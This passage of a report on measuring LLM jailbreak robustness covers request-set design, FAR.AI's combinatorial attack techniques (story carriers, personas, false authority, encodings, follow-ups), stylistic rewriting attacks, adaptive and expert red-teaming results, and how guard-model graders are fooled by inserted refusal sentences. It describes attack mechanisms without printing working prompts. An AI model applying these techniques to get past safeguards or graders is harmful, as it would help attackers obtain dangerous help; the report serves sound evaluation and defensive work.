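Twins would also help interpret FAR.AI's results. When Timm and colleagues sent their 360 requests to Fable 5 without any attack, Anthropic's API blocked every one before the model generated a reply. The filter could be detecting dangerous requests, or it could be blocking anything about explosives or pathogens.

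Results also depend on which harmless requests a test uses. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two over-refusal benchmarks and found that several models refused far more on one than on the other, so one set isn't enough to establish how cautious a model is. A test made up of legitimate questions needs, as a control, some requests that a well-aligned model should refuse, so *RefusalBench* (2026) adds 15 of them.

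### FORTRESS as a worked example

FORTRESS combines several of these precautions. Experienced red-teamers wrote its 500 public prompts, which cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. An independent expert reviewed each one. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart and its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful reply would contain. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a modernised version of the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston in which the robbers defeat current security systems, and the counterpart is a request for an account of the robbery.

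The red-teamers tested attacks on real models as they wrote. This makes the prompts more demanding, but it can put those models and similar ones at a disadvantage in a ranking. For example, a tester who keeps only requests that succeed against one model should expect that model to rank badly. To limit this bias, Knight and colleagues had about a fifth of the prompts written against models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the remaining fifth against others.

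*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (August 2026) gave FORTRESS scores for a model from the company Writer. With the standing instructions that the service adds automatically, the model scored 67.0 out of 100 for safety on the adversarial prompts and 96.4 for helpfulness on the harmless ones. Without those instructions, it scored 55.4 and 97.4. The instructions improved safety by 11.6 points and lowered helpfulness by one point. Without the second pair of scores, a reader could not have ruled out that the instructions simply made the model refuse more of everything.

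On Scale AI's leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark has an average risk score of 20.22 and Claude Opus 4.6 has 20.52, where lower is better. The margins of error are about three points, so the two models are effectively tied. Palmyra's safety score corresponds to a risk of 33.0, but it shouldn't be ranked against the other two because its developer ran only 500 prompts and used a single model as grader, while Scale AI uses a panel of three.

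FORTRESS is also limited as a model for request sets because its prompts already contain attacks, such as role play or emotional appeals. A low risk score may mean that the safeguards detect the harmful request or only the attack. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 739 of the FORTRESS prompt pairs in English and Korean, and the models generally gave less help with harmful requests in Korean. When Lee and colleagues removed the attacks, a small reduction remained for closed models, but open models gave more help in Korean than in English. Part of the apparent caution in Korean therefore came from how the attacks worked in that language. FAR.AI's approach of writing the requests first and adding attacks later makes it easier to compare results with and without attacks.

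### Signs of a bad set

Duplicates are the easiest fault to find. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity between requests in AdvBench, an older, widely used set of 520 requests. More than 45% were nearly identical to at least one other request. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a same-sized sample of school mathematics problems. If 40 of a set's 100 requests are versions of the same question, a single weakness can change the score by 40 points.

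Golchin and Wetter also found that such sets rely heavily on alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught", which real attackers have good reason to avoid. A model can refuse these requests based on the phrase alone, without detecting what is dangerous about the task.

Requests that make no technical sense are hard to spot. No model can give useful help with an impossible procedure, so refusing such a request does not make the model less useful. If the model does answer, a grader without expertise may count confident nonsense as a successful attack. Experts should remove these requests before testing begins.

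Requests that every model refuses even under attack are not necessarily bad, but they do little to help rank the models. Removing them after seeing the results would introduce the same kind of selection bias as writing prompts against one model.

Finally, the tester should ask every request directly, several times. Timm and colleagues asked each one ten times and counted it as answered if any reply gave harmful help. No model answered a Propensity request. Of the 180 DeepHarm requests, Grok 4.5 answered 15, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. A request that several models answer is probably not harmful enough, but if only one model answers it, that model's safeguards are more likely the problem. Seven of Grok's 15 answers were to radiological and nuclear requests, a domain in which the experts had agreed and Grok had labelled every request harmful.

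Those seven requests belong in the set, but the tester should report them separately because Grok answered them without an attack. If Grok answered them again during the attack test, a jailbreak would have to work on only 47 of the domain's other 65 requests (72% rather than 75%) to reach the threshold of 54.

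## Building attacks the developers did not anticipate

Once the requests are ready, the easiest way to turn them into attacks is to copy jailbreaks that researchers and hobbyists have published and run each one against every model. The results are hard to interpret because developers read the same papers and forums. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies to do poorly, since developers patch widely circulated attacks. A patch may stop one prompt without making the model better at resisting the same trick in different words.

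Developers also keep their own lists. OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.6, withstands the jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds. This is good practice, but an outsider who ran a similar list would mostly learn how carefully OpenAI maintains its own. A clean score would be little evidence of how the model handles new prompts, though a failure would still be informative, because a developer has little excuse if a famous old prompt works.

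Published lists also cover attack types unevenly. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that well-known styles such as role play dominate informal collections, while less visible mechanisms get little attention. Claude v1.3, for example, would have scored perfectly on a list of role-play prompts. A model can also appear to improve from one year to the next when only the mix of attacks has changed.

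A better approach is to sample the mechanisms that make attacks work and write new prompts for each. The tester should also combine mechanisms, since a developer may have defended against two of them separately without trying them together.

### FAR.AI's building blocks

Timm and colleagues gathered techniques from papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, and added a few of their own. They kept the mechanisms but rewrote most of the techniques with new, generic wording that works with any harmful request. The 67 techniques fall into four groups by role.

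| Role | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategies | 23 | Carry the harmful request, for example inside a story, an unfinished document or a supposed official policy |
| Augmentations | 21 | Make the model more willing to answer, for example through a persona, false authority or invented earlier exchanges |
| Transforms | 17 | Change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image, so that safety training or filters are less likely to catch it |
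| Follow-ups | 6 | Ask for more after the model's first reply, in words fixed beforehand |

The augmentations mostly exploit competing objectives, and the transforms mostly exploit mismatched generalisation, the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. Only a core strategy can work as an attack on its own. A complete attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and sometimes a follow-up. Timm and colleagues limited each attack to one transform because models often cannot read text that has gone through several.

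Each of the 21 augmentations is either present or absent, so the augmentations alone give about two million combinations. The other roles bring the total to more than 100 million possible attacks after invalid combinations are removed.

The 1,500 that FAR.AI ran are therefore at most 0.0015% of the total. A sample can be informative even when it covers a tiny share of the total, as opinion polls show. How the tester chooses the sample matters more than the share it covers. If 5% of combinations work, a random sample of 1,000 will give a good estimate of that rate, but it will almost certainly miss a jailbreak that only one combination in a million produces.

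### A random pool and an expert pool

FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations, about 43 for each of the 23 core strategies and otherwise at random. This pool gives an estimate of how common working jailbreaks are among the valid combinations, without relying on anyone's opinion about which attacks are good.

Because the techniques in the random pool vary independently, a tester can also measure what each one contributes by comparing the success rate of combinations that include it with the rate of those that don't. Timm and colleagues call the difference the technique's marginal lift. As a hypothetical example, if attacks with a certain persona succeeded 9% of the time and attacks without it 6%, the persona's lift would be three percentage points. Some techniques had a positive lift across models and domains, while others helped only in some cases.

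A single experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 combinations, again split evenly across the core strategies. The even split stopped the red-teamer from using all 500 on one favourite strategy. For each strategy, the red-teamer chose the personas, encodings and follow-ups that usually work, without tailoring them to any model or domain. This pool is meant to show what a skilled person could do with the same parts. It is much less useful for measuring individual techniques, because the red-teamer's preferred techniques keep appearing together.

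The expert did far better than chance. The table counts the combinations that were universal in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Random pool (1,000) | Expert pool (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's jailbreaks also tended to work in more domains, whereas those from the random pool often worked in only one. Much of the expert's advantage seems to come from knowing which techniques to leave out. The five techniques the expert favoured most strongly all had positive lift in the random pool, while five the expert never used had negligible or negative lift. Random combinations often include some of these unhelpful techniques.

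But the two pools exposed the same weak points. Timm and colleagues compared the pools' success rates across ten pairs of model and domain, such as Grok on explosives, using Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means the ten pairs rank in the same order for both pools. They conclude that the expert made attacks on existing weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones.

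If this is right, a tester with no expert can still find out where a model is weak, but will badly underestimate how often a skilled attacker gets through. The evidence is fairly thin, though, since it comes from ten pairs, two models and one red-teamer. The red-teamer also worked with the same 67 techniques and the same even split, and so had little opportunity to find a new kind of weakness. The correlation supports using random search in place of an expert who has the same techniques, but not in place of one who invents new ones.

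### Requests in unfamiliar styles

Most of FAR.AI's techniques come from places where people discuss jailbreaks, and developers watch those places. A tester can also borrow from fields unrelated to AI. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (April 2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests from MLCommons' AILuminate in the manner of literary, philosophical and religious texts, using five styles: a fictional tale, administrative jargon, a fragmentary text that needs interpretation, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. The new wording hides the harmful aim, and an accompanying scholarly task gives the model a reason to work out what the text means.

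Each attack is a single message, and every model gets the same attacks. Galisai and colleagues ran the benchmark's 7,047 items on 31 models. Three other models voted on whether each reply was unsafe, and people decided the unclear cases.

The attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests and 55% for the rewritten ones. The least effective style, the memoir, reached 36.8%, and the most effective, the theological debate, reached 64.7%. The rates varied little by subject, with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all between 54% and 58%, but they varied much more by developer. Anthropic's models gave unsafe replies to 17% of the rewritten requests, OpenAI's to about 42%, and several other developers' to more than 65%.

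The jump from 4% to 55% probably overstates the effect of style alone. The rewritten requests differ from the originals in both their style and their scholarly task, and the overall rates don't separate the two. Developers may also use AILuminate's public practice prompts to improve their models, which could make the rate for the original requests unusually low. And the graders counted a reply as unsafe if it engaged positively with the request and offered advice, which is less demanding than FAR.AI's requirement of specific, usable help. But these problems would have to account for a very large difference to cast doubt on the main result, which is that models that refuse plainly worded requests will often answer the same requests in an odd style.

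A tester who repeats the experiment should rewrite the harmless twins in the same styles. The five styles will become less useful now that Galisai and colleagues have published them, because developers can train on them. Testers can still take new styles from places developers are unlikely to have looked.

### Many small variations

Testers can also stay close to the original request and try many slight variations of it. Heverin did this in January 2026 with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o (*Prompt Injection Evaluations*, 2026). Heverin started with 66 prompts that GPT-4.1 refused and 65 that GPT-4o refused, which asked for things like ransomware notes, programs that record keystrokes and other malware. Each prompt had 25 variations. Some gave the model a role or made the request hypothetical, while others changed the amount of detail, added limits or made the request more abstract.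 Heverin fixed the variations in advance and coded all 3,274 replies by hand.

GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the variations and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. Yet 21 of the 66 prompts for GPT-4.1 (32%) and 18 of the 65 for GPT-4o (28%) had at least one variation that got a full or partial answer. The refusal rates measure how often a single attempt fails, while the prompt percentages measure how often at least one of 25 attempts gets an answer.

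The successes against GPT-4.1 were also concentrated in a third of the prompts, with about four successes each. If every variation had had the same 5.3% chance of success, independently of the others, about three quarters of the prompts would have had at least one. Most of the original refusals were therefore stable, while the rest tended to fail under several variations. This matters for a tester with a limited budget, because trying more variations helps to establish whether a particular refusal is weak, but only testing more requests can show how many weak refusals there are.

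The type of content requested mattered more than the wording of the prompt. GPT-4.1 gave way on 24% of the variations asking for ransomware text and GPT-4o on 16%, but neither gave way on any asking for malware code, so the models were weakest on the less dangerous material. Some variations also asked for less than the original, such as a general description without operational detail, and a model may be right to answer those. This doesn't explain away the result, because Heverin judged that the reply complied fully in more than two thirds of the successful attacks on each model.

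This kind of test needs a control in which the tester sends the original wording 25 times. Model outputs are partly random, so some refusals would probably fail even if the wording never changed. FAR.AI's repeated direct requests serve the same purpose.

### Assigning each attack to one mechanism

To claim that a suite covers the main kinds of attack, a tester needs a list of the kinds. MLCommons published one in February 2026, along with rules for using it. Maple and colleagues, who developed it for the consortium, classify attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model and ignore what harm it might lead to. There are four top-level families:

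- Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code, unusual characters or a rigid format.
- Overt carriers openly try to displace the model's rules, for instance by assigning it a persona.
- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt are arranged.

Each family divides into narrower categories, and every prompt must go into exactly one of the narrowest. Two people classifying the same prompt should choose the same category. A tester can draw a fixed number of attacks from each category and report success rates by category without counting any attack twice. Testers can add categories in later years without reclassifying old attacks, which keeps the results comparable.

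FAR.AI's combinations fit this scheme badly. A single attack may contain a story, a persona and an encoding, which belong to different families. Maple and colleagues assign each prompt to its dominant mechanism and, for now, leave out prompts without one. They also leave out attacks that take more than one message or use languages other than English. These restrictions make the results easier to explain, but they exclude many of the combinations that worked best for FAR.AI's expert.

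The two approaches are more useful together than alone. A tester can assign each technique to one mechanism, as MLCommons does, then combine techniques, as FAR.AI does, recording everything that goes into each attack. The marginal lift of each technique then shows which mechanisms a model is weak against, even though no attack used only one mechanism.

MLCommons published the classification without model scores. Maple and colleagues explain that they don't yet know how reliable automated graders are for each kind of attack. For example, a grader might miss harmful content in an encoded reply, which would make that whole family of attacks look ineffective.

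### Withholding whole families

A test suite can include every listed attack family and still predict poorly how a model will respond to a new one. Testers can check for this by leaving some families out when they design the suite, then seeing whether results on the included families predict results on the omitted ones. Statisticians test forecasts in the same way, using data that wasn't used to make them.

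The tester first sorts the techniques into families by mechanism and randomly chooses which families to withhold. Ideally, a different group builds the withheld attacks so that they cannot influence the designers of the main suite. The designers tune the suite using only the remaining families, dropping weak techniques, adjusting the wording and choosing combinations. They then freeze the suite, run it, and write down a predicted success rate for each model on the withheld families. No one runs the withheld attacks until these predictions are recorded, and those runs use the same requests, settings and grader.

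Evaluators should withhold the whole mechanism. If role play is a withheld family, for example, the augmentations in the main suite must not include personas. Small changes to an attack already in the suite don't count as a new family, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the other.

FAR.AI's design would suit this kind of test. Its attacks are spread evenly over 23 core strategies, so a tester who set aside five strategies would have about 217 random combinations on the withheld side and 783 on the other. Marginal lift can also help sort the techniques. Two techniques that help against the same models in the same domains may share a mechanism even if they look different, so it would be safer to keep them on the same side.

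The table gives invented results for four models.

| Model | Success rate, families in the suite | Success rate, withheld families |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% |
| B | 4% | 31% |
| C | 35% | 38% |
| D | 60% | 52% |

The suite ranks the four models correctly, so a rank correlation would be perfect, but it makes model B look almost as secure as A when B is much closer to C. Perhaps B's developer trained it on the common attack families, while A's developer built a more general defense. A tester should therefore compare the rates as well as the order, and decide before the test how large an error is acceptable.

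The humanities benchmark gives an idea of how large the errors can be. Suppose a tester had predicted the rate for each of its five styles from the average of the other four, and that all five contributed equally to the combined rate. The prediction would have been 53% for the theological debate, which reached 65%, and 60% for the memoir, which reached 37%. These five styles came from one team, one rewriting model and one set of requests, so families with less in common could easily differ more. The tester should therefore repeat the exercise several times, withholding different families each time, and report the worst prediction as well as the average.

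Good predictions for the withheld families would justify some confidence that the suite measures more than resistance to its own attacks. But no coverage test can show that a model will resist a mechanism nobody has thought of, because the withheld families come from the list of known mechanisms. A tester in early 2024 could have withheld each known family in turn, predicted every result correctly and still missed that rephrasing requests in the past tense could get past refusals, because that mechanism was probably on nobody's list. An average success rate over many attacks can also obscure a single attack that works, which is all an attacker needs.

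### Attackers who adapt

All of the attacks described so far are static. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says that the leaderboard, which leaves out adaptive attacks, is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, suggests how much this omission can matter. Franco tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining failures. A panel of three models voted on every apparent success and confirmed 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, in every category of harm. The attacking program found these replies after only one or two rounds of revision, with no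 human expert involved.

This is compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for either model. Each of Franco's attacks had to work on only one request, and the ten categories of harm were broader than FAR.AI's five domains. But a tester who had run only the static disguises would have concluded that both models were nearly unbreakable.

#### Expert teams

The most demanding tests use skilled people who have days to work on one model. UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated in December 2025 that the institute had found one in every system it had tested. The jailbreaks reliably drew out prohibited information nearly as accurate as that of a similar model without safeguards.

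The time needed to get past the safeguards had nevertheless risen much higher for some models. The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

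Progress has been uneven. Davies estimated that his team took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break the safeguards on the latest models from different developers. Models whose weights anyone can download are much easier to attack, because the attacker can remove the safeguards altogether. UK AISI attributes the differences between developers mainly to how much effort they put into their defences.

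In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* repeated that the institute had jailbroken every model it had tested. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which also worked on multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

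Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's system card that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but UK AISI expected that more red-teaming would uncover similar ones. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak also got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, though the model had withstood all of FAR.AI's static combinations.

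Hours of expert time are a rough measure, as Davies admits. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven for the earlier system don't show that safeguards have weakened, because one test concerned hacking and the other biology. Davies also says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so the hours could stay steady even as safeguards improve. An equally skilled person without the special access that OpenAI gave the team might need much longer.

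#### Open competitions

A competition brings in many more people, with ideas that a small team might never have. UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran one in which members of the public attacked AI agents. The institute then compared each model's resistance to successful attacks from the competition with its score on a difficult science test. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. More capable models did slightly better, but a developer cannot assume that greater capability alone will make the next model safer.

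Competitions are less suitable for ranking models because participants attack the models they expect to beat, so one model may get thousands of serious attempts and another only a few. A tester who wants a ranking has to collect the attacks and run all of them on every model, which turns them back into static attacks. The collection will also favour models that few participants chose to attack, since it will contain fewer attacks designed for them.

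#### Long conversations

An attacker can also work gradually, starting with harmless questions and adjusting each message to the last reply. FAR.AI's scripted follow-ups test this only slightly, because their wording doesn't change with the model's replies. OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 with attacks that probe the model, adapt and escalate over a conversation, using strategies from OpenAI's own red-teaming. It reports the worst result for the defender across the allowed attempts. Without its full production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors.

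OpenAI regards these results as a general indication rather than a precise measurement. One reason is that when the attacker has many attempts, a single grading mistake can turn a success for the defender into a failure. Conversations also make models harder to compare, because after the first few replies two models no longer face the same attack, and their ranking can differ from their ranking on single prompts.

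#### Automated search

Programs can run the same cycle of trying a prompt, checking the result and revising. UK AISI has shown that this kind of automated search can produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

#### Adding adaptive attacks to a comparison

A tester can add adaptive attacks where a static suite is no longer informative. If static attacks find nothing in two of four models, expert time is best spent on those two.

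The tester should give each model the same number of hours from the same team, with the same access. The team will learn as it goes, and an attack that works on the first model will save time on the second, so half the team could start with each model. The tester should also record whether the team reuses an old attack or invents a new one, since UK AISI's ten-minute and seven-hour results also differed in this way.

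If the team has a 20-hour limit and reaches it without a success, the right entry is "more than 20 hours". Entering "20 hours" would make the model look weaker than the evidence shows, and recording the model as secure would be a much worse error.

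## Judging whether a reply gave real help

The tester has to decide from the model's reply whether an attack succeeded. Checking whether the model refused is an obvious but poor method, because a model can apologize and then give the whole procedure, or agree to help and then say nothing a person could use.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) made this point in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, when refusal was still a common measure. They tried to reproduce a published result that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their grader gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply on how specific and convincing it is. They compared several graders with human scores for 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while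 their grader overstated it by 0.01.

Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success still produces large errors. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models. By that measure, translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded on 96.0% of requests, more than any other attack. When a grader following the StrongREJECT instructions scored the replies, the success rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate this grader against human labels, but in a check of 50 replies from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which few people would count as help.

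### FAR.AI's three graders

Timm and colleagues use three automated graders, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each grader scores the reply from 0 to 1, and the reply counts as a success only if all three scores reach their thresholds.

| Grader | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | How fully the reply carries out the harmful request, with usable content | 0.75 |
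| Relevance | How directly the reply addresses what the attacker asked for | 0.75 |
| Rubric | The share of the expected harmful content that the reply contains | 0.5 |

The relevance grader is needed because an attack can distort the request. If an attacker asks for a program to knock a website offline and instead gets a working page for stealing passwords, the reply is harmful but the attack has failed.

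Each request has its own rubric. To write it, the team collected ten answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, discarded those that did not comply enough, and had the same model extract the key information from the rest. They sorted the topics into harmful and harmless and counted only the harmful ones, so a safe overview of the subject scores zero. The threshold is lower because the rubric lists more than any single useful answer would need.

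This method makes DeepSeek's answers the standard for judging other models' answers. A reply that reaches the same goal in a different way may score too low, and any mistake that DeepSeek makes repeatedly can end up in the rubric. All three graders also use the same small model, so a writing style it misreads could affect all three scores.

### Checking the graders against people

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand to find out how often the graders were wrong. They counted a reply as a success only if it gave specific, usable guidance towards the attacker's original goal. For technical requests, the reply also had to be detailed enough for a specialist to check. The labellers were not specialists in the harmful fields.

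A second person independently labelled a fifth of the replies, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 perfect agreement. The labellers initially marked about 43% of the 600 replies as successes. Two people who each marked 43% at random would agree about 51% of the time. A kappa of 0.80 puts the labellers' agreement 80% of the way from 51% to 100%, so they agreed on roughly 90% of the replies they both labelled.

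The automated graders disagreed with the first human labels on 84 of the 600 replies (14%). They missed 74 replies that people had labelled successes and flagged 10 that people had labelled failures. Reviewers then labelled those 84 again without seeing the earlier verdicts. They confirmed 58 of the 74 missed successes and judged the other 16 to be failures. They also judged 2 of the 10 flagged replies to be successes.

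After this review, FAR.AI's graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes (the false-positive rate) and missed 23.6% of real successes (the false-negative rate). Their counts of working jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Both rates may be somewhat optimistic because the reviewers rechecked only the disagreements, which could only lower the measured number of errors. If a labeller and the graders made the same mistake about a reply, nobody rechecked it. Relabelling a random sample of the agreements would have shown how common such shared mistakes were.

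The validation also covers the best-defended models poorly. It included 100 randomly chosen replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after people reviewed them, none of the 200 counted as a success. This supports FAR.AI's finding that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted its attacks. But with no successes to check, the validation can't show what share of successes the graders would miss on those models. The sample did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

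### Correcting for grader error

A tester who knows the two error rates can correct the observed attack success rate. The formula comes from epidemiology, where it serves to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for automated graders. The observed rate includes the real successes that the graders catch and the failures that they wrongly flag:

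observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

With FAR.AI's error rates, an observed success rate of 50% implies a true rate of (0.50 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 64%. Out of 100 replies, about 64 would be real successes. The graders would correctly flag 49 of them and wrongly flag one of the 36 failures.

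The correction lowers the result when successes are rare, because there are then many more failures that can be wrongly flagged as successes. At these error rates, the observed figure is too high if the true rate is below about 9% and too low if it is above. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, suggests a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the share of flagged replies that are real successes. This removes false positives but doesn't add back missed successes. It would change FAR.AI's 50% to 48%, which is further from the true rate.

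The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the accuracy of the error rates. FAR.AI's 95% confidence interval for the false-negative rate is about 19% to 29%, and that uncertainty alone means the 64% could be anywhere from 60% to 70%. The correction also depends on the mix of replies used to estimate the error rates. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team chose a sample in which the graders had flagged about half of the replies. In the full test, the graders flagged a far smaller share, so missed successes could make up a larger share of all successes. The formula is therefore most reliable for attacks with an observed rate near 50%.

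*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting every model's results with the same pair of error rates can also distort a ranking. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time on each of two models, but the grader misses 10% of successes on the first and 30% on the second. With no false positives, the observed rates would be 54% and 42%. Correcting both for the average miss rate of 20% gives 67.5% and 52.5%, which widens the apparent gap between two equally vulnerable models from 12 points to 15. FAR.AI's graders missed 25% of successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% on Grok 4.3, so this problem should be small for those two.

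### What the errors do to a threshold

False positives are very unlikely to make an attack count as a universal jailbreak under FAR.AI's rule, because an attack that never worked would score about 2%, far below the required 75%. They are a much bigger problem in tests that allow many tries at each request and count a single success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader that wrongly flags 1% of failures would count about 40% of requests as successes after 50 independent tries, even if no reply contained any help.

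Missed successes, by contrast, lower an attack's score and can hide a universal jailbreak. In biology, FAR.AI's graders missed 33% of the real successes. An attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would therefore be expected to score about 48 (67%), but it needs 54 to count as universal. If the misses were random, such an attack would reach 54 only about 8% of the time.

The same calculation for the other domains shows that a single 75% threshold is not equally strict everywhere.

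| Domain | False positives | False negatives | Expected score of an attack that always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0% | 33.3% | 67% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% | 73% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% | 77% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% | 81% |
| Cyber | 0% | 11.4% | 89% |

Taken literally, the table implies that universal jailbreaks should be very rare in biology and uncommon in explosives. But Timm and colleagues found them in explosives for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and expert-guided attacks produced ten in biology for the older Grok 4.3. If an attack that works every time has only an 8% chance of passing, ten passes would require about 120 such attacks among the 500 that experts guided.

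A more likely explanation is that the error rate varies with the type of reply. The miss rate is an average that includes partial and hedged replies, which are hard to grade. The strongest attacks probably draw out full, explicit answers, which the graders miss less often. The biology figure also comes from only 60 successes, and its confidence interval runs from 23% to 46%. If the true figure is at the lower end, an attack that always worked would be expected to pass.

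False positives are also uneven. When the team made each direct request ten times, a uniform false positive rate of 2.3% would have made about a fifth of the requests look answered. Outside biology, Gemini's API let nearly all of the 288 requests through to the model, so about 60 should have looked answered by mistake, but only one did. The graders evidently rarely mistake plain refusals for help, and most of their false positives must come from more ambiguous replies.

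Grok 4.5's biology result, in which no attack reached the threshold, is hard to interpret. The API blocked more than 80% of direct biology requests to the model before it could generate anything, so this filtering may well explain the result. The graders also miss a third of real successes, so they may have missed some attacks that came close to the threshold. Timm and colleagues argue that the missed successes do not affect their comparison of models. Their argument is convincing for the large gap between the two vulnerable models and the two resistant ones, but much less so for a count of zero in one domain.

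When an attack scores just below the threshold, the practical remedy is to have people read the replies. An attack with an observed score of 65% in one domain leaves only about 25 apparent failures, which someone could check in an afternoon. Checking them is much better than applying an average correction to an unusual attack.

### Graders that react to refusal phrases

An automated grader can repeat the error of phrase matching less obviously. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues tested nine guard models, which classify requests and replies as harmful or harmless. They took replies that people had labelled harmful and inserted a sentence declining the request, leaving the harmful content unchanged. For WildGuard, one of these models, at least one of three such sentences at the start of the reply changed the verdict from harmful to harmless on 38% of the replies.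 Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, together changed it on less than 1%.

WildGuard's training data may explain this weakness. In it, 10,651 replies to harmful requests contained refusals, and all were labelled "unharmful". A model can classify those examples correctly by recognising the refusal, without checking what follows. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies were far less sensitive, with rates of about 5%, close to those for the control sentences. Refusals at the end of a reply also affected WildGuard, changing its verdict on 59% of the harmful replies in another test set.

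General-purpose models can fail in the same way when a tester instructs them to act as graders. In Gao's tests of three small models, adding one refusal sentence to the start of a reply reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts. The 88% figure rests on only 16 replies, and larger models may do better. The same sentence changed fewer than 1% of verdicts from a classifier built for grading, but an attacker with access to that classifier's weights could reverse 21 of 30 confident verdicts by adding machine-optimised text. In Gao's human check, the refusal sentence also misled an annotator about two replies that were still harmful.

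Testers can run Feng and colleagues' check on their own graders. They start with replies that people have judged harmful and the grader has flagged, add a refusal at the beginning, middle or end of each, and grade them again. They do the same with neutral sentences for comparison. If refusals change many more verdicts than neutral sentences do, the grader is reacting to the refusal phrase. The reverse test, adding an eager opening to replies that contain no help, is also worth running because a grader that counts willingness as help will produce false positives. FAR.AI's rubric should give some protection in both directions because it checks for particular content, and its human labellers had instructions to ignore how a reply opened.

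Adding more graders does not reliably correct grading errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four published graders with 6,642 human labels and found that on some kinds of request the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Their accuracy was often close to chance across different attacks and models. Graders probably do better than this in an ordinary test, because the study's sample contained only replies that another automated grader had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals. Even so, a tester should validate a grader on replies from the attacks and models in the test instead of relying on the accuracy its makers report.

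### Are jailbroken answers less capable?

A reply can pass every grader and still be wrong. FAR.AI's graders measure whether a reply is specific and relevant, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the instructions in the replies would work. If jailbreaks made models much less capable, many apparent successes would be little use to an attacker.

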